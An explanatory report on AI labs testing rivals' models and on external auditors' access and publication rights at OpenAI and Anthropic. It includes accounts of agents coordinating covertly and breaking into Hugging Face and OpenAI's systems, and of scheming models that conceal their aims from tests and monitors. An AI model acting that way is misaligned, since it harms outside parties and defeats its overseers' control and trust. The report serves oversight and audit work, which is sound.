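A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It reversed this decision in December after the companies agreed on stronger protections for its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The contract covered product supply rather than testing, but this case also shows that a developer can withdraw a competitor's access and then negotiate over restoring it.

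### The second agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to repeating the exchange in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the terms reported in Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026), the agreement would have been legally binding, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept data from the tests.

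Rai described the talks as continuing in late September, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a report that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan writes for an investment site and relied on someone else's summary. Still, no signed agreement or second exchange seems to have become public by early December 2026. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI signed testing agreements in November 2026 with four outside evaluators, none of them competitors.

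The reported terms covered only commercial models, so they would have kept the main limitation of 2025. The promise not to keep data would have reduced the risk of copying, but it might have left Anthropic without the transcript it would need if OpenAI disputed a finding a month later. An agreement could make an exception for transcripts that support a published claim, but it is unclear from the reports whether this one did.

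Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, has proposed a more demanding arrangement. In July 2026, he called for rival companies to review frontier models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, and he repeated the idea at a conference in September. Under the plan described in Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), developers would give one another early API access to models they planned to launch, and competitors would run their own safety tests and warn the public about faults that the developer had not fixed. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, Musk wanted Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to take part as well, but said his competitors had not accepted.

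This would fix the timing. But competitors might raise false alarms to delay a launch, and the public could not try to reproduce the fault without access to the model. An independent tester would have to rerun the test before anyone acted on the warning.

### Apple's impossible puzzles

Competitors don't need an agreement to test a public model. In June 2025, days before Apple's annual developer conference, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which questioned how well reasoning models reason. Apple was developing its own AI models but had no leading reasoning model to defend.

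The researchers gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached the limit on output length.

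Within days Alex Lawsen, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus listed as a co-author. He pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. Lawsen also argued that limits on answer length had cut off some Tower of Hanoi solutions, and that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle.

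Lawsen was right that the impossible puzzles should not have counted. But Claude had also failed the river crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The length limit doesn't obviously explain the Tower of Hanoi results. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes around 10,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000, although a model that works through every move before answering would need much more. Writing a correct program shows that a model knows the method, but Apple was testing whether it could carry the method out. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

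Apple's error came to light quickly because anyone can work out whether a puzzle has a solution. Secrecy affected a different part of the study. Apple could read the reasoning of Claude and DeepSeek's model but not that of OpenAI's o3-mini, so it analysed the first two in more depth and OpenAI avoided some criticism.

### Checking the benchmark instead of the competitor

OpenAI has also audited benchmarks that it and its competitors use to advertise their models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI helped choose the problems in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and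 concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests accepted only the fixes the test writers had in mind, an excellent programmer who had never seen those fixes would score at most about 84%. A model that scored much higher would probably be remembering some answers. OpenAI picked these problems for review because models found them difficult, so the 59.4% figure is a poor guide to the other 362.

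OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks, or roughly 220, were broken. Both figures depend on OpenAI's judgment of what makes a test unfair, and another company might judge differently.

OpenAI's audits undermined scores it had used to promote its own models, and other developers can inspect the same public tasks and object to particular verdicts. This gives readers some reason to trust the audits, even though a company that trails on a benchmark benefits from discrediting it. Publishing a benchmark audit is also fairly safe, because it doesn't accuse any one competitor, so none has much reason to retaliate.

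### Why competitors hold back

Rivals have more reason to dispute one another's claims of superiority than to expose faults they share, which helps explain why comparisons of coding and mathematics are so common. In the 2025 exchange, both companies' models showed sycophancy, so an Anthropic advertisement criticizing GPT-4.1's flattery would have invited questions about Claude's. A frightening story about one chatbot may also make customers and legislators suspicious of all of them.

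Competitors are nevertheless quick to criticize an embarrassing mistake. Google DeepMind's chief executive joined in mocking OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems, but a mathematician with no commercial interest in the matter corrected it.

Fear of retaliation can keep a company from publishing even well-founded criticism of a rival. Suppose publishing a damaging test earns a company $10 million in new sales, but the rival responds in kind and the feud costs each company $5 million a year, so the gain is gone after two years. Two companies that expect to compete for a long time may therefore avoid criticizing each other without agreeing to. No one has shown that AI developers are doing this, and it would be difficult to prove, since the evidence would be tests that nobody published. The arrangement is less stable with many competitors, because a newcomer with little to lose can criticize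 all the others.

Developers also worry that someone could collect enough answers from a strong model to train a cheaper imitation, a process called distillation. Ehsan regards this as a quiet obstacle to cross-testing. The argument is not very strong for released models, because a competitor can already buy answers through the API, even if the terms forbid training on them. It is stronger for unreleased models and private reasoning text, which a competitor would most need for a more severe test.

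If a competitor warns a developer in writing about a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Musk sees this as an advantage of his proposal because it would make warnings hard to ignore. Ehsan argues that it would discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. The first company to join would collect written warnings that its competitors avoid, so its lawyers will advise against joining. Both can be right, and requiring every developer to take part would remove the disadvantage of going first. But Ehsan also warns that large companies could turn mutual testing into a system of certifying one another, which would burden smaller competitors without doing much for safety.

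Companies can also cite competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as a reason not to test one another's models. But testing a public model and publishing the result would hardly count as collusion. An agreement to delay releases until both sides approve would raise more serious questions, because it could also keep products off the market. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. If OpenAI is right, competition law gives companies little reason not to test.

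Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This would presumably cover a fault in one of these areas but not a competitor's inflated benchmark score. Companies would be allowed to share what they know, but they would not be required to test anything.

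## What are external auditors allowed to see and publish?

Auditors who examine an AI company's private records work under a contract that sets what they may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Until recently, most of these contracts covered a short test of a model that was nearly ready for release. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation, in which auditors work inside the company for weeks or months. The two companies then agreed to very different terms with auditors.

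### From the finished model to its training

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was about to launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such tests are meant to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Auditors still run such tests, and METR published a summary of one, for Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026.

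Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't want. A scheming model can pass such a test only if it is good at choosing when to act on those aims and nobody can follow its reasoning closely enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Training might produce both conditions. Halfway through training, a model may still write down its aims in plain words, and later training may stop it from doing so without changing the aims.

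Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning in ten models during training and retrains each one until its reasoning looks harmless. The retraining removes the bad aim from five of them but only teaches the other five to stop writing about it. If those five also conceal the aim during the final test, all ten pass. The retraining record would give an auditor reason to worry about all ten models, which the finished models alone would not.

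Apollo therefore wants auditors to look at three more kinds of evidence:

- Checkpoints from the middle of training. The developer can run the auditor's questions itself, but an auditor with direct access can follow up on odd answers.
- The training data, including the tasks and the rewards. A test can show that a model misbehaves in the test, but only the data can show whether training rewarded it for misbehaving.
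- A log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

Apollo intends to sell or otherwise provide this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Even so, a clean final test is weaker evidence than it looks if a developer's own corrections can hide a fault, and only the developer's records show how many corrections there were. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also favours testing at intervals, for instance when a model still in training passes the previous best score.

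Tests done just before release also miss what a model does earlier inside the company, where the most serious incident of 2026 began.

Auditors gained access to internal material in stages. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The following March, METR (2026) described an exercise in which an outside researcher had attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and only some METR staff saw a redacted version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Because Anthropic was revising its text in response to the review, METR published two versions of the review and explained how they differed.

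A reviewer who reads a company's argument still relies on the company for most of the facts in it. Working inside the company should reduce that reliance, though how much depends on the contract.

### An audit after the fact

In July 2026, OpenAI was using cybersecurity problems to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. More than a thousand of the agents began coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and the group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then invited three researchers from safety non-profits to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

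OpenAI set the terms. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and that the first invitation, from 29 July, was for two days. OpenAI asked them back twice, for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

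According to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last of the two extra visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Cotra said they learned on that last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had kept to two days, METR would have published a much poorer account, perhaps without knowing it.

The logs were also too long for three people to read. OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 transcripts, so the team had AI models read most of them. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out. METR said it had not noticed the model lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. Wijk found the model credulous because it often accepted the agents' own explanations of what they were doing. The auditors could partly check for this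 by reading the important passages themselves, but they probably would not have read a passage that the model failed to flag.

METR published its 91-page report on 26 August. In it, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases marked in the text. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting auditors after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. This concern can influence a report without any contract clause, and readers can't measure how much it influenced this one.

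Still, OpenAI let METR publish a great deal that embarrassed it. OpenAI's own 38-page report, published at the same time, covered the whole two months of the incident in less depth, and most of the alarming detail about the agents' behaviour came from METR. The scope of the investigation is harder to defend. METR examined only one week, and even an honest account of that week could give the public the wrong impression of the other seven. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

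METR had called for a standing procedure soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, weeks before METR's own report appeared. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, companies would systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Outside researchers would then not have to wait for a company to invite them after an incident.

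### The fight over editorial control

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of its talks by 8 October.

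The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to stop a person embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea would protect secrets but weaken one of Apollo's main arguments for outside auditors, that they can build expertise across several companies.

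Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

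Neither company's reply flatly contradicts the story. Anthropic disputed a description of "all" its discussions, but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some reports. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over whole texts, which does not rule out considerable control over parts of them. Its "standard practice" also did not apply in every case. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more openness next time.

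Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the talks, but it also saw an existing contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Such clauses are normal when one company hires another, but in an audit, the information a company considers confidential is often what shows whether its model is dangerous. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

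### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In the first tier, evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

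Only METR was in the third tier. Six of its staff received Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

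According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This may matter as much as access to the computers, because employees can mention things the auditor hasn't thought to search for.

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio was in the first tier and reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It said its other partnerships, including one with Accenture's AI business Faculty, were at an early stage. So "outside evaluators have reviewed this model" could refer to a group that can publish whatever it likes about Anthropic's risks or to one that needs permission for anything it publishes.

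Apollo's essay offers a good explanation for the ban on architecture. Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so a company can protect them by keeping the auditor on its own machines and limiting how much can leave. But a model's architecture can be described in a few sentences. Once an auditor knows how a competitor's model is built, no security system can remove that knowledge, and the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

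The ban may still limit what METR can conclude. Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning works well only if the model does its important thinking in writing, and the architecture partly determines whether it could do that thinking without writing it down. METR might be able to find out by experiment, or from a general description that reveals little, but it could not check the design itself.

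Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way banking regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

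METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. METR can question saved versions of the model from that run and read records of the training and monitoring. It sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

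**Transluce** will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and look for what they miss.

**Goodfire**, which specialises in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

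**Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. It has the most detailed public terms of the four, and is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which here means covertly working against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
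4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

Writing the claims down first lets readers know what Apollo set out to check, so they can notice if a claim is missing from the final reports. It also shows that each claim needs different evidence. The first needs training data and rewards, the second needs experiments, and the third needs records of what models did at work.

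The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model attempted subversion 20 times during internal use. If the monitoring system had an independent 50% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance of it missing all 20 would be about one in a million, so a clean record would be excellent evidence against that many attempts. If it had only a 10% chance each time, it would miss all 20 about 12% of the time. It therefore makes sense that Apollo will cover the first claim in one report and the other three together in a second.

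The design's weakness is that Apollo will mostly find what the four claims lead it to look for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but again not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redaction affects what readers can judge.

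OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a complaint about the company might reasonably decide not to approach Apollo.

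Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team saw a warning sign during training and carried on. Apollo can look for the warning in the training records. If it can't find one there, it can ask OpenAI to attest that this happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

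This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, and a company takes a greater risk by signing a false statement than by keeping quiet. The right to report a refusal is also valuable, because readers learn that something is missing, though not what it is. Refusing to confirm a trivial technical secret could look much the same in print as refusing to confirm a serious failure, unless Apollo can describe the subject without revealing the answer.

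### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | Access | Staff interviews | Redaction right | Publication veto | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Not reported | Anthropic approves the whole report | Yes | Not reported |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first | Not reported | Yes, but the evaluator may challenge it publicly | No | Not reported |
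| Anthropic, third tier (METR, six staff) | Similar to the company's risk assessors; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Yes, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories, which METR may challenge publicly | No | No end date reported |
| OpenAI and Apollo (six staff) | Material on four claims, for agreed models and periods | Approved employees; attestation rule | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | No, but see the attestation rule | Four months |
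| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Not reported | Confidential material | None reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers | Confidential material | None reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | Not reported | Confidential material | None reported | Not reported |

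METR can follow a lead from one system to another at Anthropic, and it can search one training run very thoroughly at OpenAI. Because the auditor is the same in both cases, the difference in terms must come mainly from the developers or from how far each negotiation had progressed.

### Was this employee-like access?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge by promising evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms fell well short of that. By her reading, only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees, and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him,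 so he knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. It also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote at the time that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

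OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

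The critics are right about the promise, because an employee doesn't need to have a colleague approved before discussing work with them, and can usually read about a project without first naming a claim to test. The lack of standards is a fair reason for OpenAI to start cautiously, but Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier despite the same lack of standards.

OpenAI has a better case on depth. On questions such as whether training rewarded subversion, six people with the training data, the rewards and the checkpoints can run a far more severe test than any outsider could, and they don't need access to Slack to do it. The restrictions most hinder the search for problems that nobody has thought to ask about. The Hugging Face investigators found one of the most important facts about the incident on a visit that wasn't in the original plan, and an assessor confined to agreed claims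 and periods will have fewer chances to make such discoveries. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the programme exists and also say clearly that it doesn't fulfil the pledge, which seems right.

### Four levels of assurance

Companies can call almost any of these arrangements an independent assessment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to distinguish them. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify and are unrelated to Anthropic's three numbered tiers.

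- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The auditor gets some non-public information but takes much of what the company says on trust. This is about as far as the best practice went when Brundage and colleagues were writing.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor deeper access and extends to how the company is run, so that fewer conclusions rest on the company's word.
- **Level 3** moves towards continuous checking, with broad access and much less reliance on trust.
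- **Level 4** is meant to hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. It would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They think the top two levels still need research.

A short test before release reaches Level 1 at best, and an auditor with only an ordinary customer's access would fall below it. SecureBio's review and the Hugging Face investigation also seem to reach Level 1. The investigators saw very sensitive logs, but OpenAI chose the week and supplied the data, and the investigators learned on the final visit how incomplete the earlier data had been. Apollo's assessment could come close to Level 2 on its four claims, because Apollo can check them against training records,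 but it doesn't cover how OpenAI as a whole manages risk.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to a full Level 2, since it covers practices and incidents as well as models. If METR stays for years and keeps its access between reports, the arrangement would begin to resemble Level 3. None of the arrangements approaches Level 4, because the auditor works largely on the company's systems and reads records that the company keeps. A company determined to deceive could alter those records or leave things out.

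## What did METR's 2026 audit of Anthropic find, and who can check it?

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. This matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI helps build better AI. But readers have to take much of the finding on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

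According to Sam McCandlish, the project began well before Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators and was separate from that promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes McCandlish as a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer.

### The claim and its threshold

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report runs to 186 pages, covers February to July, and keeps the risk from automated research at "low", though with less conviction than before. By then Anthropic's models scored so high on its best tests of research tasks that the tests could no longer show much improvement, so the argument depended more on the actual speed of Anthropic's research.

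The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research and development (R&D) since its previous report. METR calls this an early warning threshold. The dispute is over whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the comparison is with how fast the same work would go without AI. Anthropic has to estimate that speed because its researchers now use AI extensively, so it can observe only the speed with AI.

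Anthropic gave further figures in its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. Both figures are consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2".

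### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews with key employees, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones.

METR's summary of the data, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code volume, and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data, ran analyses, and commented on METR's work. METR thought they probably knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration. Their help must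 have prevented many misreadings, but it also meant that Anthropic took part in the analysis of its own company.

Three of the unreleased models were recent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Brinsa writes that METR did not use these models and did not ask to. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them. It did see sample tasks, which helps guard against a badly designed test, but running a few of its own benchmarks on Model 4 would have been a stricter check.

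### How METR reached 1.9

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI and which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline by using the day most Anthropic employees got access to each one. Its main estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which would be the case if, for example, they had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer version, that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

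The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The scale itself is also uncertain, because a combined score has no natural unit. Going from 5% to 15% on a very hard benchmark may be more or less progress than going from 50% to 60% on an easier one, depending on what METR assumes about task difficulty. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

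All of these estimates are above 1, so it seems fairly certain that Anthropic's scores rose faster than before, but much less certain that they rose twice as fast. Overall, METR judged the speedup to be "around twice", and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's explanation that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Understated earlier progress could account for the whole difference. In the example above, if the real earlier pace had been 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be only 1.4 times the earlier pace.

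Benchmark scores also don't cover everything researchers do. AECI measures well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. A model may improve quickly at these tasks but slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

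### Counting only the public models

The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, but the added data also affects conclusions about what kind of change took place.

Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and a single breakthrough adds another 9, they rise by 19 that year, just as they would if the pace had permanently increased to 19. Only the gains in later years can show which happened, by either falling back to 10 or staying at 19. Models 2, 3 and 4, which outsiders could not test, supplied some of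 that later evidence and made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

| Estimate of acceleration | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of AECI, with those models |
| 1.4 times | METR's analysis with models from all developers |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's analysis under other assumptions |
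| Around 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | METR's overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted |

### How much of it was AI?

METR had Anthropic's figures on training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration in progress. That was the obvious alternative explanation, because more training compute usually produces a better model. Steady growth in compute would not explain an acceleration, since it already contributed to the earlier rate of progress.

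This still leaves other causes, such as a larger staff, better ideas, or more compute for experiments rather than final training runs. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. METR reached the 80% figure by judging several kinds of evidence, some of it redacted, so readers can't recalculate it.

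The interviews suggested how AI might have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

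These two numbers could both be right. Suppose half the time it takes to produce a better model goes on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run. If AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. But the 50% is invented, and other values would make the polls consistent with almost any overall speed-up, so the polls do little to support METR's estimate.

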